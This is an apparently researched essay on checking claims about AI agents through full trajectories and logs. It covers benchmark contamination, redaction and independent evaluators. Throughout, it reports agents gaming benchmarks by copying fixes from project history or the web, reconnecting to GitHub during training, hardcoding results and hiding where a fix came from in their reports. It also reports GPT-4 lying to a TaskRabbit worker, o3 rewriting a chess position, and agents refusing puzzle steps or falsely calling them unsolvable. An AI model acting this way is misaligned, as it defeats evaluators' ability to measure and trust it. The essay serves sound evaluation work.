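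The 345 wrong fixes came from dozens of agents, and the leading agent's score on the Verified set fell only from 55% to 53.6%. The runner-up fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, tying the two. Weak tests had therefore distorted the ranking more than the overall estimate of what agents could do. The true number of wrong fixes is probably higher, since Yu and colleagues could examine only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and their new tests will have missed some faults too. The agents date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about the benchmark than about today's agents.

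Correct behaviour is also only part of what a software project needs. The title of a March 2026 note by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, gives its main result: *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. "PRs" are pull requests, and "main" is the official version of a project. A maintainer may turn down a fix that behaves correctly because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or will make later changes difficult. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a fix is wrong, so the rejections in the METR note cannot simply be added to the errors that Yu and colleagues found.

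Approval by an outside reviewer doesn't prove quality either. Apple approved the app that Kapoor and colleagues' agent submitted, although its promotional picture had obvious formatting errors and its sound switch did nothing, which anyone could have discovered by pressing it.

### Cloudflare's borrowed tests

Cloudflare's vinext, the rebuilt version of Next.js, benefited greatly from the extensive tests Next.js already had, because an agent could keep changing its code until they passed. Cloudflare reported that vinext covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers to programmers, built websites up to 4.4 times as fast, and made the files visitors download 57% smaller.

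Kapoor and colleagues report that outsiders who examined Vinext found security weaknesses. These reviewers also pointed out that many of Vinext's functions came from existing software. Vinext runs on Vite, a popular tool for building websites, and Vite and one of its add-ons supplied those functions. The speed of the builds may therefore be due as much to Vite as to the agent.

The security weaknesses are not surprising in a project built this way, because most tests check that software does what an ordinary user asks and rarely check everything it should refuse to do for an attacker. An agent that works until the tests pass may therefore leave a vulnerability that no test covers. vinext is still an achievement, but its 94% coverage measures only how many functions exist. A company deciding whether to put vinext on a public website also needs to know how safe those functions are.

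### What the code leaves out

Reviewers who run all of these checks still cannot tell how many attempts came before the published one. FastRender's agents ran for a week, but Willison learned from Lin that the work had begun in November as a personal side project. Lin later described the failures along the way. A single agent lost track of the plan and kept announcing success too early. A group of 20 agents coordinating through one shared file waited on each other so long that they got about as much done as one to three agents. In a later design, the agent in charge had so many duties that it sometimes stopped assigning work. Lin also moved to a new repository and rewrote the instructions between runs.

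None of this reflects badly on Cursor, whose first post had already mentioned some of the failed designs. But the week-long run used a scaffold and instructions that a skilled engineer had spent months improving. A company that gave the same model a one-line request for a browser should expect a much weaker result.

The code also doesn't show whether anyone helped the agents during the run. Willison reports Lin's statement that nobody could steer the system once it had started, only stop it. If so, all the human guidance came before and between runs. An outsider has to take Lin's word for this, because a line that an engineer suggested mid-run looks the same as one that an agent came up with alone.

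A reviewer also can't always tell from the code where a solution came from. An agent writing page layout code might work from the official web standards, which Lin had included in the project, reproduce what the model had memorised from Servo, or look up Servo's code during the run and rewrite it. All three could lead to the same few hundred lines, and only the record of the run would show whether the agent had opened Servo's files.

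## What do full trajectories show that the finished product does not?

Suppose the developer with the calendar program has already fixed her leap-year bug and wants to know whether an agent could have done it. She gives the agent a copy of the program from before the fix, but forgets that the copy includes the project's full history, including the later commit that contains her fix. Ten minutes later the agent has a correct fix. A shortened version of the trajectory might look like this.

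| Minute | What the trajectory records |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer asks the agent to fix the leap-year bug and make sure the tests pass |
| 1 | The agent runs the tests, and one fails |
| 4 | It changes the rule for leap years, two more tests fail, and it undoes the change |
| 6 | It stops and asks whether to continue; the developer tells it to keep going until everything passes |
| 7 | It looks through the project's history and opens a commit from three weeks after the copy it was given |
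| 8 | It makes the same change as that commit, line for line |
| 9 | All the tests pass |
| 10 | It reports that it found the faulty year check and corrected it |

The finished code is correct and matches the developer's fix, but short fixes often look alike, so the match alone is weak evidence of copying. The trajectory shows that the agent did copy the answer. It also shows that the agent's first idea failed, that it continued only because the developer told it to, and that it didn't say in its closing report where the correction came from.

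She wanted to know whether the agent could fix a bug that nobody had fixed yet, and she can't learn that from this run because the agent copied the earlier fix. Copying it would have been sensible if she had only wanted a working calendar.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete log into three parts. The inputs are the task, the standing instructions and the tools. The execution is the loop in which the model writes something, a tool responds and the model continues. The outputs are the final submission and its grading, including what the grader received and the reasons for its decision. A reader can see which files an agent opened from the execution alone, but also needs the instructions to judge whether opening them was cheating. In the developer's case, the instructions did not rule out using the project's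 history.

A reader can also compare what an agent told people with what it did. The logs of the App Store project, for instance, contained a phone number the agent had invented.

### Reading the future fix

Some SWE-bench tasks left the answer where agents could find it. Each task resets a project to a point before the maintainers fixed an issue, but in 2025 Kahn and colleagues at Meta reported that some agents had searched the project's history for later versions and found the official fix there. Outsiders could see this because SWE-bench publishes trajectories along with scores.

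The SWE-bench team thought their code for hiding the later history was sufficient, but it wasn't, and they corrected it. They said the problem had surfaced late because it seemed to affect only recent models, perhaps because of how companies train them. That explanation is plausible because in reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its code passes the tests, and a copied fix passes as well as an original one. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the usual routes to later versions before training their model, but as training went on, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download it again.

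Copying can raise scores by less than its frequency suggests. The makers of another model, IQuest-Coder-V1, reported 81.4% on SWE-bench. Researchers then found that the agent had looked up the answer in the project's history in about 24% of its trajectories, but the corrected score was still 76.2%.

### Did the agent need to look?

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. Cursor later checked how agents were getting their answers on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain described the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

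Cursor built an auditing agent that read 731 trajectories by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting. The auditor saw each task and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, and decided whether Opus had retrieved the known answer. Seeing the result might have led it to scrutinize successful runs more than failed ones.

According to the auditor, the agent retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. In 57% of all trajectories, it found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's own history.

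Some trajectories also show what led the agent to search. One task, from a related benchmark, involved a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but couldn't, because the copy of jq on the test computer was newer than the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page with the hidden tests and the official answer. A third obtained the hidden test files and copied the exact error message the tests required into its code.

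Cursor then repeated the tests in a sealed environment. It removed the project's history before each run and blocked internet access except to approved sites for downloading libraries. The table includes results from SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
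| Pro: Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro: Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual: Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual: Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual: GPT-5.4, highest setting tested | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Multilingual: Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 came out ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the open environment and behind both in the sealed one.

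On Pro, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieved fixes, which accounts for about 55 of its 87 points. When Cursor blocked the main ways of retrieving fixes, the score fell by only 14 points. The agent must still have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up, if its results on all the other tasks stayed the same. That would mean it often looked up answers it could have worked out. A trajectory shows how an agent got its answer, but finding out whether it needed the source requires running it again without access to that source.

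The sealed score is also an imperfect measure of ability. Blocking the internet cuts off legitimate help, such as documentation, and the model can still use fixes it memorised in training. NeuronFeed reports that an OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks, including tests that are too strict about how the programmer implements a solution. Such a test will pass an agent that copies the official fix but may fail one that writes its own equally good fix, so some of the 14 points may reflect bad tests.

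Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells Composer, which competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and because it recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. The finding is more credible because Composer had the largest gap in the study and Jain wrote that Cursor does not treat the model's standard Pro score as reliable. A more serious weakness is that Jain does not report how often the auditor agreed with human readers, although the fall in the sealed scores provides some independent confirmation.

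The figure of 63% also depends on the set-up. Cursor used older copies of the test environments, from before SWE-bench removed the future history. Agents also tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. The company Superconductor found similar behaviour in its tests. Of 49 solutions it classed as contaminated, 12 came from agents that had searched GitHub, ten with Grok 4.5 and two with Composer 2.5.

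### A trajectory for every pass

Sometimes an agent's developer breaks the rules, rather than the agent. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, accepts results from companies that run their own agents. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock Labs, seemed to have taken first place. Its developers had given it 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of five minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 of the 80 tasks and shortened it for three. The Terminal-Bench team thought the developers had acted in good faith. The developers resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 came first again.

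When Terminal-Bench later tightened the rules for version 2.0 of its leaderboard, it named that case and three others:

- OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside OB-1's program. Terminal-Bench removed the agent from the leaderboard, and the company apologised publicly.
- QuantFlow had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot. It said this was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the agent and invited the company to resubmit.
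- ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero.

Terminal-Bench now requires developers to submit a trajectory for every passing run. An agent acting as judge reads them all, and a run that involved reward hacking scores zero. If the developers themselves cheated, Terminal-Bench takes down the whole submission. Developers can challenge the judge's findings, and Terminal-Bench promised to publish the judge so that they could check their runs before submitting. Publishing it is fair to honest developers, though a dishonest one could use it to find out what the judge misses.

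Trajectories would not have exposed all four cases equally well. A downloaded solution appears in the log as a tool call, but a changed time limit appears in the settings instead. A solution hidden inside the agent's program might show up only as a suspiciously quick answer. Terminal-Bench therefore also checks the configuration automatically and asks its users to report problems.

Leaderboard organizers can reasonably ask for logs of passing runs only, because a failed run can't inflate a score. Understanding why an agent fails, or what damage it does when it fails, requires the logs of failed runs too.

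### What failed runs contain

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They published the logs of both passing and failing runs, 2.5 billion tokens in total. The average log is about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

The researchers examined 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results). They used Docent, a tool in which language models search logs for behaviour that the user describes. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the official answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On the other two benchmarks, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

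The logs also showed that in about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle it had not caused, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions told agents not to guess, so some models withheld correct answers they weren't sure of. Kirgis and colleagues found a larger distortion in the airline tasks of τ-bench, where errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the best agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. Developers may therefore benefit from publishing their agent's failures.

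Failures with the same score can differ greatly in their consequences. An agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card number in a failed attempt. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which would be much worse for a customer than an unfinished booking.

Even successful runs contained errors. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents almost never finished without at least one failed tool call. If today's agents are at all similar, a long demonstration video in which nothing goes wrong has probably been edited. Agents that corrected a mistake during a run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed as those that did not, so errors along the way do not mean that an agent is weak. Part of the difference may be that mistakes on easy tasks are easier to correct.

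The log analysis also revealed a mistake in the evaluation itself. A scaffold supplied with τ-bench included real test examples among the examples it gave the agent. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the results. They would not have found the mistake from the agents' answers, because it was in what the agents had received.

### What Nim's teachers missed

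Psychologists learned the same lesson about inputs in the 1970s, when several research groups reported that apes could form sentences in sign language. In a famous example, the chimpanzee Washoe was in front of a swan when a trainer asked what she saw, and she signed "water bird". She seemed to have invented a name. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, pointed out that she might have named the water and then the bird. To tell which she had done, readers would need to know whether she regularly put the describing word first, but with minor exceptions, her trainers had not reported the order of her signs.

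Terrace's team collected much better data on their own chimpanzee, Nim. They recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs and found clear patterns. In two-sign combinations, for example, "more" came first 974 times and second only 124 times. They ruled out the explanation that Nim merely tended to put certain signs first or last, and it began to look as if he was following a rule of grammar.

While preparing to publish, Terrace watched a video he had already seen at least a dozen times. He noticed that the teachers were making Nim's signs about a quarter of a second before Nim did. He had missed this before because he had always watched Nim's hands. Further analysis of the tapes showed that the teachers' signs had prompted most of Nim's, and he abandoned the conclusion that Nim could form sentences.

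Nim's 19,000 sign combinations were not selected highlights, unlike the anecdote about Washoe and the swan, but they could still mislead. His teachers whispered into a recorder whether each sign was spontaneous or prompted, yet they overlooked many of their own prompts. A complete list of an AI agent's outputs can mislead in the same way if it leaves out what people typed. Even an honest presenter may list their own interventions incorrectly, so readers need the full record to check.

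### Alarming demonstrations

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) applies this history to research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept that AI systems might scheme, but they think much of the evidence consists of striking examples without counts or comparisons.

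OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes how the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which could not do it itself. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

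Google's operating system has the same gap in its evidence, with no public prompt and no log. The missing record may make Google's agent look more capable than it is and OpenAI's model look more dangerous than it is. A reader who asks for one log should also ask for the other.

Counting how often a behavior occurs is useful only if the behavior is well defined. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program. They accept its finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible "hacks", in case the model was trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves may just be mistakes.

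A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique online and agreed that any claim about how often a model misbehaves needs counts and control conditions. But a single example can still show that a model is capable of behaviour too sophisticated to be an accident, or disprove a company's claim that its model always follows certain rules.

Summerfield and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They compare the problem to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. She may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated observation can settle which. The two positions are mostly compatible, since one bad call disproves "she always calls correctly" whatever the reason. But even for a single example, readers need the complete trajectory to see whether a researcher suggested the violation or the model came up with it itself, because a suggested violation is much weaker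 evidence.

The researcher who replied disagreed more strongly about language. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to papers that describe models as "pretending" or "understanding", because they thought the results did not justify those words. The researcher argued that papers without such words would be much harder to follow and no more scientific. Trajectories let readers separate what a model did from how the researchers described it, though they don't resolve this dispute.

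Observers can also be too sceptical. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a "mimicry trap", in which people accept that an animal or machine did something impressive but dismiss it as imitation or contamination. Dismissing all of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro as copying would be an example, because Cursor's auditor found no retrieval in 37% of them.

### Years of reading

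A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, to read a log of 200 million tokens. Reading a sample helps find common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in one run out of a hundred, someone who reads 20 runs at random has an 82% chance of seeing no cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives this as a reason not to rely on spot checks, and has built an AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating.

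*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to analyse logs carefully. The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions.

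The researchers' worked example began with agents that did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity puzzles. They read some of the low-scoring runs and found that agents had declined to take important steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only some of these refusals, because models refused in many ways. The researchers then had a language model sort whole trajectories into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In a test on 400 samples, the model chose the same category as a human reader 99% of the time.

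When the researchers reviewed those results, they noticed that some agents had given up on a puzzle by claiming it was unsolvable. Their definition of refusal had not covered this, so they changed it. The scanner's 99% agreement with human judgement had shown that it applied the definition as a person would, but not that the definition was complete. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. A scanner may do much worse on subtler behaviour, as a language model did when Luo and colleagues had it look for selective reporting in AI research projects.

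Dubois and colleagues list several mistakes that language models make as scanners. Some start solving the task in the log instead of judging it, report passages that aren't there, overlook things in the middle of a long text, or favour the output of models similar to themselves. It helps to split long logs into parts, make the scanner cite the lines it relies on, and compare the verdicts of different models. People also need to check some of the runs the scanner did not flag to find out what it misses. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the runs Docent had flagged, which shows how often its flags were right but not how many cases it overlooked.

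Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag about 59 runs, and only nine of those will contain cheating. This is a minor problem if the question is whether an agent ever deleted a database, because a person can quickly check each flag. In such cases, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on missing as few incidents as possible. A claim about frequency, such as Cursor's 63%, is harder to support because missed cases and false alarms both distort it.

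For people who have time to read only a few trajectories, Dubois and colleagues suggest successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Google's team found the flaw in its operating system run after noticing that the agents had finished too quickly.

### Gaps in the record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but even the full text can leave out things that influenced what they did, and some providers show only a summary or nothing at all. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases. Some researchers took this as a sign of deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the omission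 alone doesn't show an intention to hide anything, because nobody knows how often a model should be expected to mention such a hint.

Tool calls are firmer evidence than written reasoning. If an agent opened a file with the answer in it, the scaffold can record that, whatever the model wrote about its reasons. But a model that remembers a fix from its training doesn't need to open such a file, so its trajectory may look just like that of an agent that worked out the fix itself.

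Logs can also be incomplete even when nobody means to mislead. The text an agent receives comes partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that provides the model, so even the evaluators may find it hard to reconstruct. Analysts also remove some runs. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and unfinished runs before starting the analysis, which is reasonable for comparing models. In a demonstration, however, the unfinished runs may be the ones that crashed and had to be restarted by hand. Even a complete trajectory of one run doesn't show whether ten earlier runs failed.

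A presenter could also edit the log, which is usually a text file, to delete the line in which somebody helped. Readers can check the log by repeating the recorded steps from the same version of the program and seeing whether they get the same results. They can also compare the times in the log with the project's commits and the bill for the model. A careful forger could make all of these agree, so it is safer if someone other than the presenter runs the agent and keeps the log. Kapoor and colleagues did this for their leaderboard, but they were testing models that anyone could pay to use. A company has reasons not to give an outsider its unreleased model or a customer's private code.

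## Why are artefacts withheld, and what can replace publication?

Presenters have six common reasons for keeping records of an agent's work private. Each justifies withholding only some artefacts, but a company with a good reason to withhold one file often withholds everything.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Scaffold code and standing instructions | The task prompt, the number of runs, human interventions |
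| Rivals training on trajectories | The model's full reasoning, perhaps long series of tool calls | The times, the outcome, the cost |
| Personal data | Names, messages, passwords | The steps around them |
| Licences | Code that belongs to a customer or another company | The presenter's own prompt and a description of the work |
| Unpatched security flaws | Details of the flaw, until users have a fix | How many flaws people have confirmed |
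| Test answers leaking into training data | Questions, answers, and trajectories that contain them | Scores and the number of runs |

A good scaffold can take months to develop, so a company may reasonably keep it from competitors. The prompt it gave the agents is usually less valuable. Google could have published its prompt for the operating system and kept the agents' standing instructions private.

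Developers worry that publishing trajectories would help rivals with distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a better one. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps. If the model is already on sale, though, one published run adds little to what a rival could collect by paying for access. The argument for withholding trajectories is stronger when the model is unreleased. Distillation doesn't justify hiding the number of attempts in either case, because that number can't be used to train a model. OpenAI, for example, kept its model and most of the prompts private but disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 mathematics problems.

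Presenters can often avoid problems with personal data and licences by choosing a suitable task. For example, a company can show an agent repairing software in a public project instead of a customer's. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of the App Store experiment even though the agent used email and developer accounts. Logs from an agent that deals with hundreds of real customers are harder to release, because removing every identifying detail takes a lot of work.

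Secrecy about security flaws should end once users have had time to install a fix, but test answers need protection for as long as the test is in use. Kapoor and colleagues point out that answers can leak into training data as close paraphrases as well as word for word, so deleting the official answer from a log may not be enough. A tester can instead publish complete logs for a few tasks and stop using those tasks in the test.

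### What each substitute can verify

When a presenter has a good reason to withhold something, there are five main substitutes for publishing it.

| Substitute | What it can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Private access for an independent evaluator | Anything the company lets the evaluator see, including failures | Anything the company holds back; readers also have to trust the evaluator |
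| Redacted logs | The order of the steps and any interventions left in | What the missing passages contain |
| Product access | How the current product does on new tasks | What happened in the original run |
| A public live run | Delays and failures during that run | Earlier attempts, preparation, help given off screen |
| A cryptographic commitment | That a document existed by a certain date and has not changed | That the document is true, complete or typical |

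Private access can answer the most questions, but only for the evaluator.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's report

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its substitute is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions.

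The evaluators' reports mostly concern the risks of Anthropic's models rather than demonstrations of what agents can do, but they show what an outsider can learn from private evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on these risks and let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a fuller internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

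Someone with only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal report, so they could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions.

A company can also give a misleading impression by oversimplifying its private evidence. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review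 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sometimes the evaluator finds a plain error. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it noticed that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

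Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal what a developer has missed. In 2026, Anthropic had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and the agent found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, and that staff discovered the gap only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Publishing logs on that scale would have been impractical, and few outsiders could have read them.

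### A verdict without the evidence

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators were involved and that the company could not veto their conclusions, although it could remove the evidence for them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

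Assessing a company through private access takes a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated a speedup of about two times, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see it cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

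Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. An evaluator can report that a company dropped a check but can't learn what the check would have found.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that the law holds accountants who audit a company to a stricter standard of independence.

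These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, because it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment but used free tokens from Anthropic. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Its specific findings, such as the miscounted survey answer, therefore deserve more trust than an overall judgement that depends on hidden evidence. A second evaluator with no ties to METR would help.

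Checking a demonstration should take much less work than assessing a whole company. Google could show an evaluator the unpublished records of its operating system run without showing them to competitors.

### What a redacted log can hide

A company can also publish the log with the sensitive passages removed. If every step stays in order, with its time and type, readers can still count the interventions and see when the agent used a tool. They also learn much more if each removed passage is replaced with a label such as "customer's address" instead of a black bar.

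But leaving one passage out of a log can change what readers conclude from a run. If the developer with the calendar program published her agent's log and replaced the seventh minute with "private project history", readers would see that the agent had opened something and then fixed the bug, but not that it had opened the answer.

Someone who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions can reduce this problem. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. An outsider could read the full log of a demonstration and make a similar statement about its redactions in an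 afternoon or two, if the log is short.

### Letting outsiders try new tasks

Product access is the best way to find out whether an agent can do tasks beyond those demonstrated. The three researchers at Answer.AI found, without logs from Cognition, that Devin failed at most of the work they gave it. But people can't use access to verify an earlier run, as with Google's agent teams.

Access can also come too late, or with conditions. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to let outsiders test models before release and to offer legal "safe harbours", which are promises not to punish researchers whose safety tests would otherwise break the terms of service. They say independent evaluators often find problems that a company's own testers miss, because those testers concentrate on threats they already know about. But a company running the model on its own computers may be able to see the outsiders'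 test questions, so a tester who wants to reuse secret questions needs an agreement that the company will not store them or train on them.

### Eighty hours in public

A public live run makes it harder to hide failures and waiting time. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude Plays Pokémon, where viewers could watch both the game and the model's written reasoning. They saw Claude stuck in a cave for about 80 hours. A highlights video could have cut from the cave's entrance to its exit, showing that Claude could get through but not how badly it did.

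A stream still doesn't show what happened before it started. Viewers of the Pokémon stream could see the agent's moves, but not how many versions of the scaffold its builder had tried. Live video also doesn't rule out human control, as Tesla's remotely operated robots showed.

AI Village, run by the nonprofit AI Digest, has several agents work in public on open-ended goals. In its early months, visitors could write to the agents, so some interventions came from the audience. Working in the open also exposes other people to the agents' mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in the Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Live runs are therefore best suited to tasks where errors do little harm and no private data appears on screen.

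### How a hash fixes a document

A presenter who must keep a document secret for now can use a cryptographic hash to prove later that they had it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file with a standard public formula. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash or to recover an unknown file from its hash.

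Suppose the developer has a log that she can't publish until a customer's contract ends.

1. She adds a long random number to the log, so that nobody can guess its contents and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. She calculates the hash of the whole file. With the common formula SHA-256, it has 64 characters.
3. She posts the hash somewhere that records the date and that she cannot alter.
4. When the contract ends, she publishes the file, including the random number.
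5. Anyone can calculate the hash of that file and compare it with the one she posted.

If the two match, she had exactly this file by the date of the post. The match doesn't show how long before then she wrote it, or that the log is true, because an invented log can be hashed too.

A hash also doesn't rule out that the person who posted it selected the log. She could post hashes for ten runs and later reveal only the log of the one that succeeded. She could even hash two predictions, "the agent will pass" and "the agent will fail", and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

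She can make selection harder by posting a numbered list of all her hashes and promising to release the log behind each one by a fixed date. If she posts 20 hashes and releases 19 logs, readers will know that one is missing. Even before she releases any, they will know that there are at least 20 logs. But the list can't prove that it includes every run.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic used hashes in April 2026, when it reported how well its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release but gave selected organisations access so they could start fixing the flaws. Because software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, Anthropic could describe only a few of them.

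For some of the other flaws, Anthropic published a hash of a document about the flaw. It promised to replace each hash with the document once the maintainers had had time to act, at most 135 days after telling them about the flaw. For flaws it had told the maintainers about by 7 April, when the report appeared, the deadline was no later than 20 August.

When Anthropic publishes a description of a flaw whose hash it released earlier, readers can confirm that the description was written before the hash was released. They still can't tell from the hash how much people helped the model, how many false alarms the model raised, or whether the thousands of other flaws are real.

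Critics concentrated on those gaps, objecting for example that Anthropic's experts had checked only 198 of the model's flaw reports by hand. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. If the company chose the 198 at random, that figure is accurate to within about four percentage points, and an estimate in the thousands is reasonable. The figure is much weaker evidence about the remaining reports if the company started with the most promising ones.

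Another dispute concerned a test in which models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos succeeded 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test environment lacked some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos's rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published these qualifications itself, but some enthusiasts left them out when they repeated the 72% figure.

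An outside analysis found that much smaller, freely available models could spot many of the flaws Anthropic described. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could find them. However, the analysts showed the smaller models the relevant pieces of code, while Mythos had to search whole programs.

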